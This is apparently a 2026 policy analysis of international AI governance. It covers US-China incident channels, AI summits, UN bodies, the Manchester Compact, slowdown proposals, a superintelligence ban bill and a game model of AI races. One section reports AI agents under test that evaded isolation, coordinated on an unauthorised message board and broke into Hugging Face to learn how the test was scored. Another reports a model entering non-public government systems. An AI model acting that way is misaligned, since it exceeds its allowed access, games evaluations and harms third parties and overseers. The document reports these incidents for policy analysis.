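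At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily. He said that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. This is a good objection to AI limits modelled on missile treaties, which depend on counting weapons, but it applies less to the hotline, which didn't limit weapons or require data about them.

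### If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese platform

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

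The victim could easily have been foreign. A month earlier, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, was unlikely to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would be much quicker to suspect one.

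Suppose the 700 agents had broken into a Chinese platform of the same kind, and the channel had already existed in the form the two governments have made public.

OpenAI might have noticed first, from its own records, or the Chinese company might have, from strange activity on its servers. The September texts would not have required OpenAI to tell the American government. If the Chinese company had noticed first, Beijing would have faced an unexplained break-in from American computers. Bessent has spoken of warnings about a government's own models, so the victim's government has no stated role. The 1971 agreement handled this better because it let either side ask for information about an unexplained incident.

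American officials would then have had to decide whether the incident was serious. They could reasonably have decided it was not, since the agents had attacked a private company, nobody had been hurt, and American security was not at stake. Chinese officials could just as reasonably have considered it serious, because hundreds of agents had escaped their limits and worked together against a Chinese target. The incident was clearly serious under the test suggested above, which is whether the other side might take it for an attack. The channel's public terms do not specify which government's judgment counts.

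Next, someone in Washington would have needed to know whom to contact. The obvious person is He Lifeng, who led the talks, but he is a vice-premier responsible for the economy and would have had to pass the message to the police or the cybersecurity authorities. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in July, so an alert sent at 3 p.m. on a Friday would have arrived at 3 a.m. on Saturday.

A useful first message could have been short. It might have given the time the attack began, the internet addresses it came from, whether it was continuing, and what OpenAI was doing to stop it. It could not have explained why the agents acted as they did, which took investigators weeks to study. The channel's public terms do not require any of this information.

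Beijing would also have had to believe the message, and a government that had ordered the attack would have just as much reason to call it an accident. Washington could have made its account more credible by including something the Chinese could check, such as a promise that all traffic from the listed addresses would stop within ten minutes. A spy agency could keep that promise too, but only by giving up its operation, so the promise would be stronger evidence than a bare denial.

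The 1971 rule would have obliged the United States to make every effort to stop the agents, but the AI channel has no such rule. A sensible one would have required OpenAI to shut down the agents and keep its records, while China protected its servers and refrained from retaliating for a fixed period, perhaps a day, unless the attack continued. Waiting would be risky for China, so it would probably want the same promise from the United States for accidents with Chinese models.

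Such a promise would be harder to apply to the many Chinese models that anyone can download. If a user in Brazil ran one and it attacked an American hospital, the Chinese government might not know, and the developer could not switch it off. The attack would presumably still count as an incident involving China's models under Bessent's phrase. Washington would then expect a warning that Beijing might be unable to give, and might take Beijing's silence as a sign of guilt.

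## Wider agreements: the G20, the United Nations and the middle powers

A warning system between the United States and China does not include Brazil, even if someone there is running a dangerous model. Several leaders therefore want wider agreements. But each additional country makes an agreement harder to negotiate, so it matters which countries are indispensable.

### Who has to take part

The smallest agreement would include only the United States and China. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A rule that both countries obeyed would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power and nearly all the companies that build frontier models. Two governments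 can also agree faster than twenty, which matters if AI keeps improving as quickly as it did in 2026.

If such a deal made American and Chinese rules strict, developers could avoid them by training their models on chips in a third country, such as the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are helping to build a huge data-centre campus. To prevent this, every state that hosts large data centres would have to apply the same rules. Countries that export nuclear technology faced a similar problem. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier governments agreed on common conditions for their sales, so that a buyer refused by one could not go to another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China, and still operates without a treaty.

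One argument for including every country is fairness. A country with no data centres can still lose its hospital records to an AI agent built by a company over which its citizens had no say. The practical argument is that a serious incident could begin almost anywhere, because anyone can download many capable models and run them on rented computers. A reporting system that left some countries out would miss some of the early signs.

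However, a negotiation among all states would probably focus on capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computers and institutions, rather than on safety. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Poorer countries have good reason to want that help, but it would do little to stop a laboratory in California from losing control of a model.

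Which countries should join an agreement therefore depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Rules for training frontier models could begin with two states, as long as the host states joined before companies had time to move. Incident reporting becomes more useful with every country that joins, and it requires little of most of them.

### What four AI summits produced

The AI summits began with a wide membership and modest aims. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that they should study it together. In Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit's statement but the United States refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that regulation could paralyse the technology, as Stan (2026)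 recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

The British government also refused to sign in Paris, saying that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Burnham will be asking other countries to sign a text on global standards less than three years after Britain refused to sign one.

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | Notable refusals |
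|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | None |

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only texts that both the United States and China have signed, and neither requires governments to do anything specific. The New Delhi Declaration mostly lists voluntary projects. This suggests that the two countries will sign the same document if it is weak enough, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to strengthen it later.

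The summits' side effects have been more useful than their declarations. Bletchley led to the *International AI Safety Report* and to government testing bodies in several countries. In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety plans and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below limits they chose themselves. Nobody could penalise them for breaking the promise, though.

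Emmanuel Macron tried again on 9 November 2026 with a meeting that issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The text states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone; the Government of the Netherlands published a version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Finland and other governments joined companies and researchers in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents.

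OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The criticism is fair, but the shutdown promise improves on most earlier promises because an evaluator could test it. A company that agreed to a surprise drill would have to show how long it takes to stop a model on every computer it controls.

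### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members and reports each year on what researchers know about AI. The Global Dialogue is a meeting where all 193 member states can discuss AI. But when the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

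Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its first report came out in July 2026 and made no policy recommendations, because the chairs thought they would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out probably makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but an annual report may be out of date by the time ministers discuss it. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, and by November METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months.

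The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion among specialists, some of whom thought the meeting had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate runs for three years. The UN could therefore end up with scientists reporting on AI but no regular meeting of governments to consider their findings.

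Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit, which Trump left before the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will probably have its headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI industries.

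The specialists whom Tanner and colleagues brought together noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and thought the organisation was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. In their view, China has so far helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy. The organisation could still become important if it offers cheap computing power or training, which most governments told the UN they wanted. It is less likely to restrain frontier developers, because few members other than China have any, and China has little reason to create a body that could overrule it.

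The United States has also been gathering partners through Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of using AI for growth. Washington is therefore willing to make international agreements about AI, but it objects to agreements that supervise it.

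### The Manchester Compact as a diplomatic project

AI was not a priority for Burnham or his team shortly before he took office in the summer of 2026, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. But on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker" and help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it is close to the United States and the EU and also works with China, India and Brazil (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

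The plan gained its name and its four guardrails, on control, transparency, outside checks and misuse, on 30 November. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit in mid-December. The Prime Minister's Office describes these as "for discussion", so Burnham is not asking anyone to adopt them in Miami. Britain then has about eleven months to turn them into an agreed text before its own summit in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham has said that waiting until November would be too slow. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timeline could shift dramatically, given how much has changed in Burnham's first four months.

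No other government appears to have endorsed the compact by name. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) points out that Burnham is seeking support for the proposal and that nobody has agreed to it yet.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that leaders issued on 21 September, is the best guide to who might support it. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents, much as Burnham later did. They went further than he has by asking UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

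Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of countries at 21 by the next day. But of the 19 countries in the G20, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye were on the original list. The United States, China, India, Japan, France and Britain were not. Burnham may have kept his distance so that he could act as a broker, but he would still start with only a minority of the G20 signed up.

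Politico compares Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009, during the financial crisis. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of the Politico article, says Burnham hopes to repeat Brown's success in bringing rich countries together to tighten financial rules. Brown's task was easier because the crisis had already shown that banks were dangerous, and the American president, Barack Obama, wanted the summit to succeed. Burnham is asking governments to act before a disaster, and the American president opposes him.

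Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. This order makes some sense, because a British law alone could not bind companies in California and might persuade them to release their models elsewhere. But AISI still has no legal power to inspect a model, so other governments could reasonably ask why they should promise independent checks that Britain has not made compulsory. A short British law giving AISI a right of access would answer that objection, and Parliament could probably pass one before November.

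### The American request to the G20

On 1 September 2026 the United States opened a two-day G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina. A White House official had said that Washington would ask the other members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Stan found the guest list unusual for a meeting of governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia came in person, and Elon Musk joined by video.

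*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead even though its own advisers disagreed about AI strategy. The administration's position could therefore change, but Burnham can hardly plan on that.

Britain could draft the Manchester Compact to comply with the American request. A text that sets standards and leaves each government to apply them would create no institution. Burnham has not asked for a new body, and the independent experts in his plan could work for national institutes or private evaluators. Trump may still reject such a compact, since he told the UN that he would resist efforts to rein in AI, but he could not object that it creates an institution.

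The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a joint text, but the others have sometimes gone ahead anyway. At Hamburg in 2017, they noted that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement and reaffirmed their own support for it. In Johannesburg in November 2025, they adopted a declaration that included AI while the United States stayed away, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes. A compact among the other members would suit a project mainly about using AI well, but a compact on self-improving AI would be missing the United States, which has about three-quarters of the largest supercomputers' power.

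Burnham could ask the American companies to sign separately, as they did in Seoul and Paris. That would be better than nothing, but nobody could enforce those promises either.

### The sovereignty objection

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American objection in a post on X after Xi's visit to Washington. Stan quotes him as writing that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control".

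The argument depends on two claims. The first is that an international body should not make AI rules for American voters, because they can remove a president who regulates AI badly but cannot remove the body's members. The second is that talks about risk tend to lead to such bodies, so a government that doesn't want one should keep the talks narrow from the start.

The claim about voters is persuasive when a body can bind a country against its will. Few international bodies can do this, and the G20 cannot. The claim about drift has some historical support, since the ozone talks ended in binding limits. But the United States helped write the Montreal Protocol, which set those limits, and the Senate approved it with no votes against.

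A more careful version of the objection would be that even words without legal force have effects. Stan points out that national governments cite G20 language when they make their own rules, so a sentence about oversight in a summit communiqué might encourage India or Brazil to regulate American companies. This would burden those companies, but it would not take away American sovereignty, because every country can already regulate what companies sell on its territory, as the EU did when it passed its AI law without seeking US approval.

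Defenders of the Manchester Compact can reply that shared standards need no world authority. The best example is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up at Brown's 2009 summit to coordinate financial rules. The United States is a member, and the board has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone. It recommends standards, and national regulators decide whether to apply them. Stan reports that, in the week of the North Carolina meeting, the board's chair warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

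AI has its own precedent in the principles, including human oversight, that the G20 endorsed in 2019, during Trump's first term. Kratsios, who was already advising the president on technology, had welcomed the document they drew on. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, studied nine years of G20 texts and found that they remained cooperative on AI under different presidencies, despite the rivalry between the great powers. None of these texts led to a world regulator, and a sceptic could say that this is because they called for so little.

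The banking example also shows the drawback of having no authority. In 2017, regulators agreed on the last part of the Basel III rules, which set how much capital banks must hold. At the start of 2026, the United States had still not applied it, and Britain had postponed it to 2027. A ten-year delay is tolerable for bank capital rules, but it would make a standard for self-improving AI worthless if the warnings about that technology are right.

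Kratsios's objection is much stronger against the institution that the September signatories want UN members to explore. A body that could "enable verification" might send foreign inspectors into American laboratories, and it would need some power to be worth creating. But other countries have sovereignty too, and their voters can't remove the American president either. A state also loses control of its own affairs if an AI escapes from a foreign company and causes its power grid to fail.

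### Albanese's appeal to the two giants

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made this point more gently. In a television interview on 20 September 2026, just before the UN meetings, he said of the United States and China, "they're the big two giants here and so we want to see cooperation". He added that Trump would naturally act in America's interests, but that there was "a need for all of us to act in the interests of humanity", according to Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026).

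He also called for a pact similar to a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to keep humans in control (Information Age, *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*, 2026). The comparison only partly fits. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and barred the other members from acquiring them. An AI treaty on that model would let the United States and China keep their frontier models while Australia promised not to build any. That would require little of Australia and would not address the danger Albanese described. He wants the two leaders to restrain themselves, so the Soviet–American arms limits of the 1970s are a closer parallel.

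The way the two superpowers negotiated the treaty is more relevant. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries then won changes, including a stronger promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament. Middle powers could similarly hope that the two leading powers in AI will settle the core of an agreement and that other countries will improve it before they sign.

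Albanese was also campaigning for Australia to win a seat on the UN Security Council. Australia and Finland are the two candidates for two seats in 2029 and 2030, and The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports that he is using his country's record on technology to win votes. The campaign helps to explain why he made the appeal that week, though it does not make the appeal wrong. Trump and Xi agreed on their dialogue and incident channel five days later, but Albanese can claim little credit for that because officials had been planning the talks since July.

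### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Albanese prepared a speech telling a summit on multilateralism, held just before the UN General Assembly, that middle powers "must accept their responsibility to play a stronger role", The Queenslander reported. Their ability to do so depends on what they have that Washington, Beijing or the AI companies need.

Britain's main asset is expertise in testing. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that AISI gives the country a standing that money cannot buy. In April, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute, and that Britain would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle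 powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Burnham has since offered AISI's help to other countries. Offering this help is a good way to win friends, but threatening to stop testing a company's models would put little pressure on the company. It would lose some useful advice but could still release them.

Withholding chip-making equipment would be a far more powerful threat. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed the September statement. But the Netherlands already bars ASML from selling those machines to China, so it has little left to withhold from China. To pressure the United States, it would have to stop supplying the factories in Taiwan that make most American companies' AI chips. Washington could retaliate by cutting off the American parts that ASML's machines need. The effect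 would also be slow, because the millions of chips already in data centres would keep working. The Netherlands could perhaps use this threat as part of a large group, but hardly alone.

Some middle powers have cheap energy and land for data centres. They could make safety rules a condition of building there, for example by requiring developers to report any incident on their local computers within a day. The rules would have to be light or adopted by many countries, since companies could otherwise build somewhere less demanding. At present such countries could affect only a modest share of the world's compute, as only about 10 per cent of the computing power of the largest supercomputers is outside the United States and China, according to the UN panel.

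The best source of influence for Germany, Canada, Australia and the other signatories is probably their markets. They buy a lot of American AI, and the companies would not want to lose those customers. But these countries also need the product, and a government that fears being cut off is in a weak position to threaten a boycott. Manthorpe wrote that commentators outside the United States panicked when the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model in the summer. Tanner and colleagues say that many members of Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models.

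One response is to join an AI coalition led by the United States. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for one at the G7 summit in June, and Canada supported the idea. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* warned that the US government's habit of acting alone against AI companies could undermine the coalition. Members would get better access to frontier models but would have little power to object if the United States developed AI too fast.

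Middle powers could instead make it easier for companies to deal with them. The 20 countries behind the September statement, and Britain, could agree on one safety test that a company must pass before selling a frontier model to their public services. A company might prefer this to taking 21 tests. AISI could help design the test, each country could enforce it under its own law, and neither the United States nor China would have to sign anything. Aviation regulators similarly rely on one another's checks of new aircraft.

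The test would not cover models that companies never sell. A developer could use its most capable system internally to build the next one, and sell only older models that had passed the test. Recursive self-improvement would begin inside the company, where foreign buyers have no influence, so the governments of the United States and China would still have to deal with the danger that worries Burnham most.

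## Slowing AI development by agreement

The most direct way to keep AI from advancing faster than people can oversee it is to develop it more slowly. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals, and a country may lose its lead, so most people who favour slowing down want companies and countries to do it together. They disagree about what should slow or stop, and for how long.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

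In a slowdown, companies keep building more capable models but spend longer on each one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this "pacing" and says it would not halt training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

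Delaying a model's release may not slow AI development. Suppose a company finishes a model in May and holds it back until evaluators have tested it in August. If its staff spend those three months using the model to design a successor, development continues as fast as before. A slowdown would have to cover the work inside the company to address Burnham's worry about self-improvement.

A conditional pause stops frontier training only if something else happens first, such as rivals pausing or a sign of danger appearing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Researchers at Fudan University analysed a similar proposal, in which frontier laboratories in several countries would suspend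 work together, subject to verification. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

A ban on superintelligence forbids a kind of system, so a company could improve its models as fast as it liked until they came near the forbidden level. Because nobody can yet measure that level reliably, people who want a ban usually also want a pause, to keep developers well away from it.

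No leader appears to have endorsed a ban or a pause, even a conditional one. The closest is a statement Finland's president published in September, which suggested an institution that could convene states when AI reaches certain levels of ability. Those states might agree on a pause, but the statement doesn't propose one. Burnham's four guardrails don't limit the speed of AI development. The best-known people who have asked for a slowdown are heads of AI companies.

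### How Trump and Xi answered the calls of September

Amodei published his essay less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him the same day, as did Elon Musk of xAI. Amodei wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI, or at least to promise not to develop biological weapons with it. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

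Trump first replied on 13 September, in Ireland. He said "We can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". Soon afterwards he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage, and told the audience over speakerphone, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress" (Forlini (2026), *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). On 26 September, after Xi had left, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out working with China on AI, because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

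Trump gave two separate reasons for not slowing down, that the danger is imaginary and that the United States is ahead. A frightening accident might change his mind about the danger, but he could still refuse to slow down because he fears losing the lead.

Xi does not seem to have answered the calls himself. On 14 September his foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Forlini concluded that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. Trump clearly had, but the conclusion is a little strong for Xi. Guo was attacking the debate in the United States, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards and human control at the White House ten days later. Xi might accept some restraint on terms he considered fair.

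Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese state-media account had set out one such term in August. The account wrote that before "substantive" talks could begin, Washington must prove that American AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The Chinese also suspect that a slowdown is meant to protect the American lead. Amodei gave them grounds for this suspicion by asking for a speed limit while still opposing sales of advanced American chips to Chinese buyers. Forlini quotes Brosi Babic, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, as calling the essay "self-serving editorializing". Even if Amodei is sincere, a Chinese official can see that a speed limit combined with chip restrictions would benefit the United States.

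The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, had urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI. The texts the governments published after the visit promise an exchange of views on risks but do not mention speed. The US government has made a little progress on the first step of Amodei's plan, placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei credits a White House accord with recommending similar steps to the whole industry.

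### The superintelligence bill in Congress

On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had used a broader definition in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That definition included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so, which would have banned AGI too. Even the narrower definition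 sets a much lower bar than the usual one, which requires a system to far exceed the best people. A system could meet the bill's definition by being slightly better than people at most tasks.

The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, developers would need a charter from the department and would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. The department would also look for warning signs, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or modify its own functions. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what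 the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

This way of ending the pause would give the president a lot of power over its length. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who wanted to end it could fill the posts with industry allies and issue minimal rules within months.

The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and use tools such as export controls, but it would not bind anyone abroad. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry decides for itself how much risk to take. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry about China.

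Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it is not enacted before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

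### The argument for an agreement

The case for an agreement between governments has four premises:

1. AI that could cause a catastrophe may arrive soon.
2. No state can prevent this by itself.
3. Each leading state would rather that all of them held back than that all of them raced.
4. Each can check whether the others are keeping their word.

If all four premises are true, the leading states share an interest in an agreement and have a way to sustain it. The premise that they can check on one another raises a large technical question, while the other three depend mainly on forecasts and motives.

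The best reason to doubt the timing of a pause is that people have called for one too early before. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked laboratories to pause for at least six months. Amodei thinks that made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. A premature pause delays benefits such as new medicines and may make governments less willing to act when the danger is real. Expert forecasts of advanced AI still differ by a decade or more, so a pause today could also be premature.

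The usual reply is that pausing too late is worse than pausing too early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones, which would be far more intrusive. It also argues that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. These are convincing reasons to prepare for a pause now, but weaker reasons to begin a very long one, because starting too early does more harm the longer the pause lasts.

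Trump's confidence in the American lead suggests an objection to the claim that no state can prevent a catastrophe alone. If the United States reaches very powerful AI first, it might use that AI to build defences and to stop anyone else from doing something reckless. It could also use part of its lead to work on safety and still get there first.

But the lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without involving others, they thought the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A lead also doesn't protect against an accident in the leading country, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Part of the objection still stands, because one state can do a great deal. Most frontier developers are American, so strict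 American rules would remove much of the immediate danger and gain some time, even if they could not prevent a catastrophe permanently.

The claim about preferences is the weakest. A government that expects to win a race may prefer it to a truce, and a government that is behind may think a truce would keep it there permanently. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a "once‑in‑a‑lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power". If Xi hopes to overtake the United States and Trump expects to stay ahead, both may want the race to continue.

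Supporters of an agreement can answer that the two men cannot both be right about who will win, and that if people lose control of AI, the winner suffers too. A treaty could also offer the country in second place something in return, such as access to chips for permitted uses. There are some signs that Beijing might listen. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025, in which he compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work, though this comparison does not commit China to anything. Trump has said that he prefers the race, so at present the premise is probably false of at least one of the two governments, but that could change quickly if he came to believe in the danger.

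### A game between two states

A simple game illustrates how much a government's choice depends on its beliefs about the danger and about its rival. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The table gives the payoffs, with the row state's first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state gets one more point by racing whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies.

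Now suppose that racing is dangerous to everyone. Unless both states hold back, each faces an expected loss D, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | −D, 4 − D |
| **Race** | 4 − D, −D | 1 − D, 1 − D |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. The expected payoffs are:

- Restrain: 3p − D(1 − p)
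- Race: p(4 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − D) = 1 + 3p − D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves pD − 1, so restraint is better when p is greater than 1/D. If D is 1.25, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. If D is 2, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If D is 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice, because p cannot exceed 1.

The result fits Trump's position quite well. Someone who thinks that the feared events "won't happen" has a D near zero and should race even if the rival is certain to hold back. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would subtract 20 points has a D of 2. The two could disagree completely about policy even if their values were identical. A leader who comes to believe in the danger still needs some confidence that the rival will hold back, and a treaty with inspections is one way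 to provide it.

Racing remains the better reply to a rival who is certain to race, however large D is, because the model treats two racers as no more dangerous than one. In reality, a second racer probably adds danger, since each pushes the other to cut corners. If the second racer added a loss of more than 1 to each side, and D were also more than 1, restraint would be better whatever the rival did.

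The model leaves out much else. Its two states choose once and simultaneously, whereas real states can restrain themselves partly, watch what happens and change course. Both sides have the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead. The two governments may estimate D differently, in which case each needs a different level of trust. The model has no third countries, and in it a government's decision to restrain its companies takes effect at once, with no lobbying, lawsuits or cheating. Because the numbers are invented, 80 and 50 per cent are illustrations, not estimates of how much trust Washington and Beijing need.

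The formal study of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does no harm if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for ability minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind another team winning safely, to 1, where it minds that as much as a disaster.

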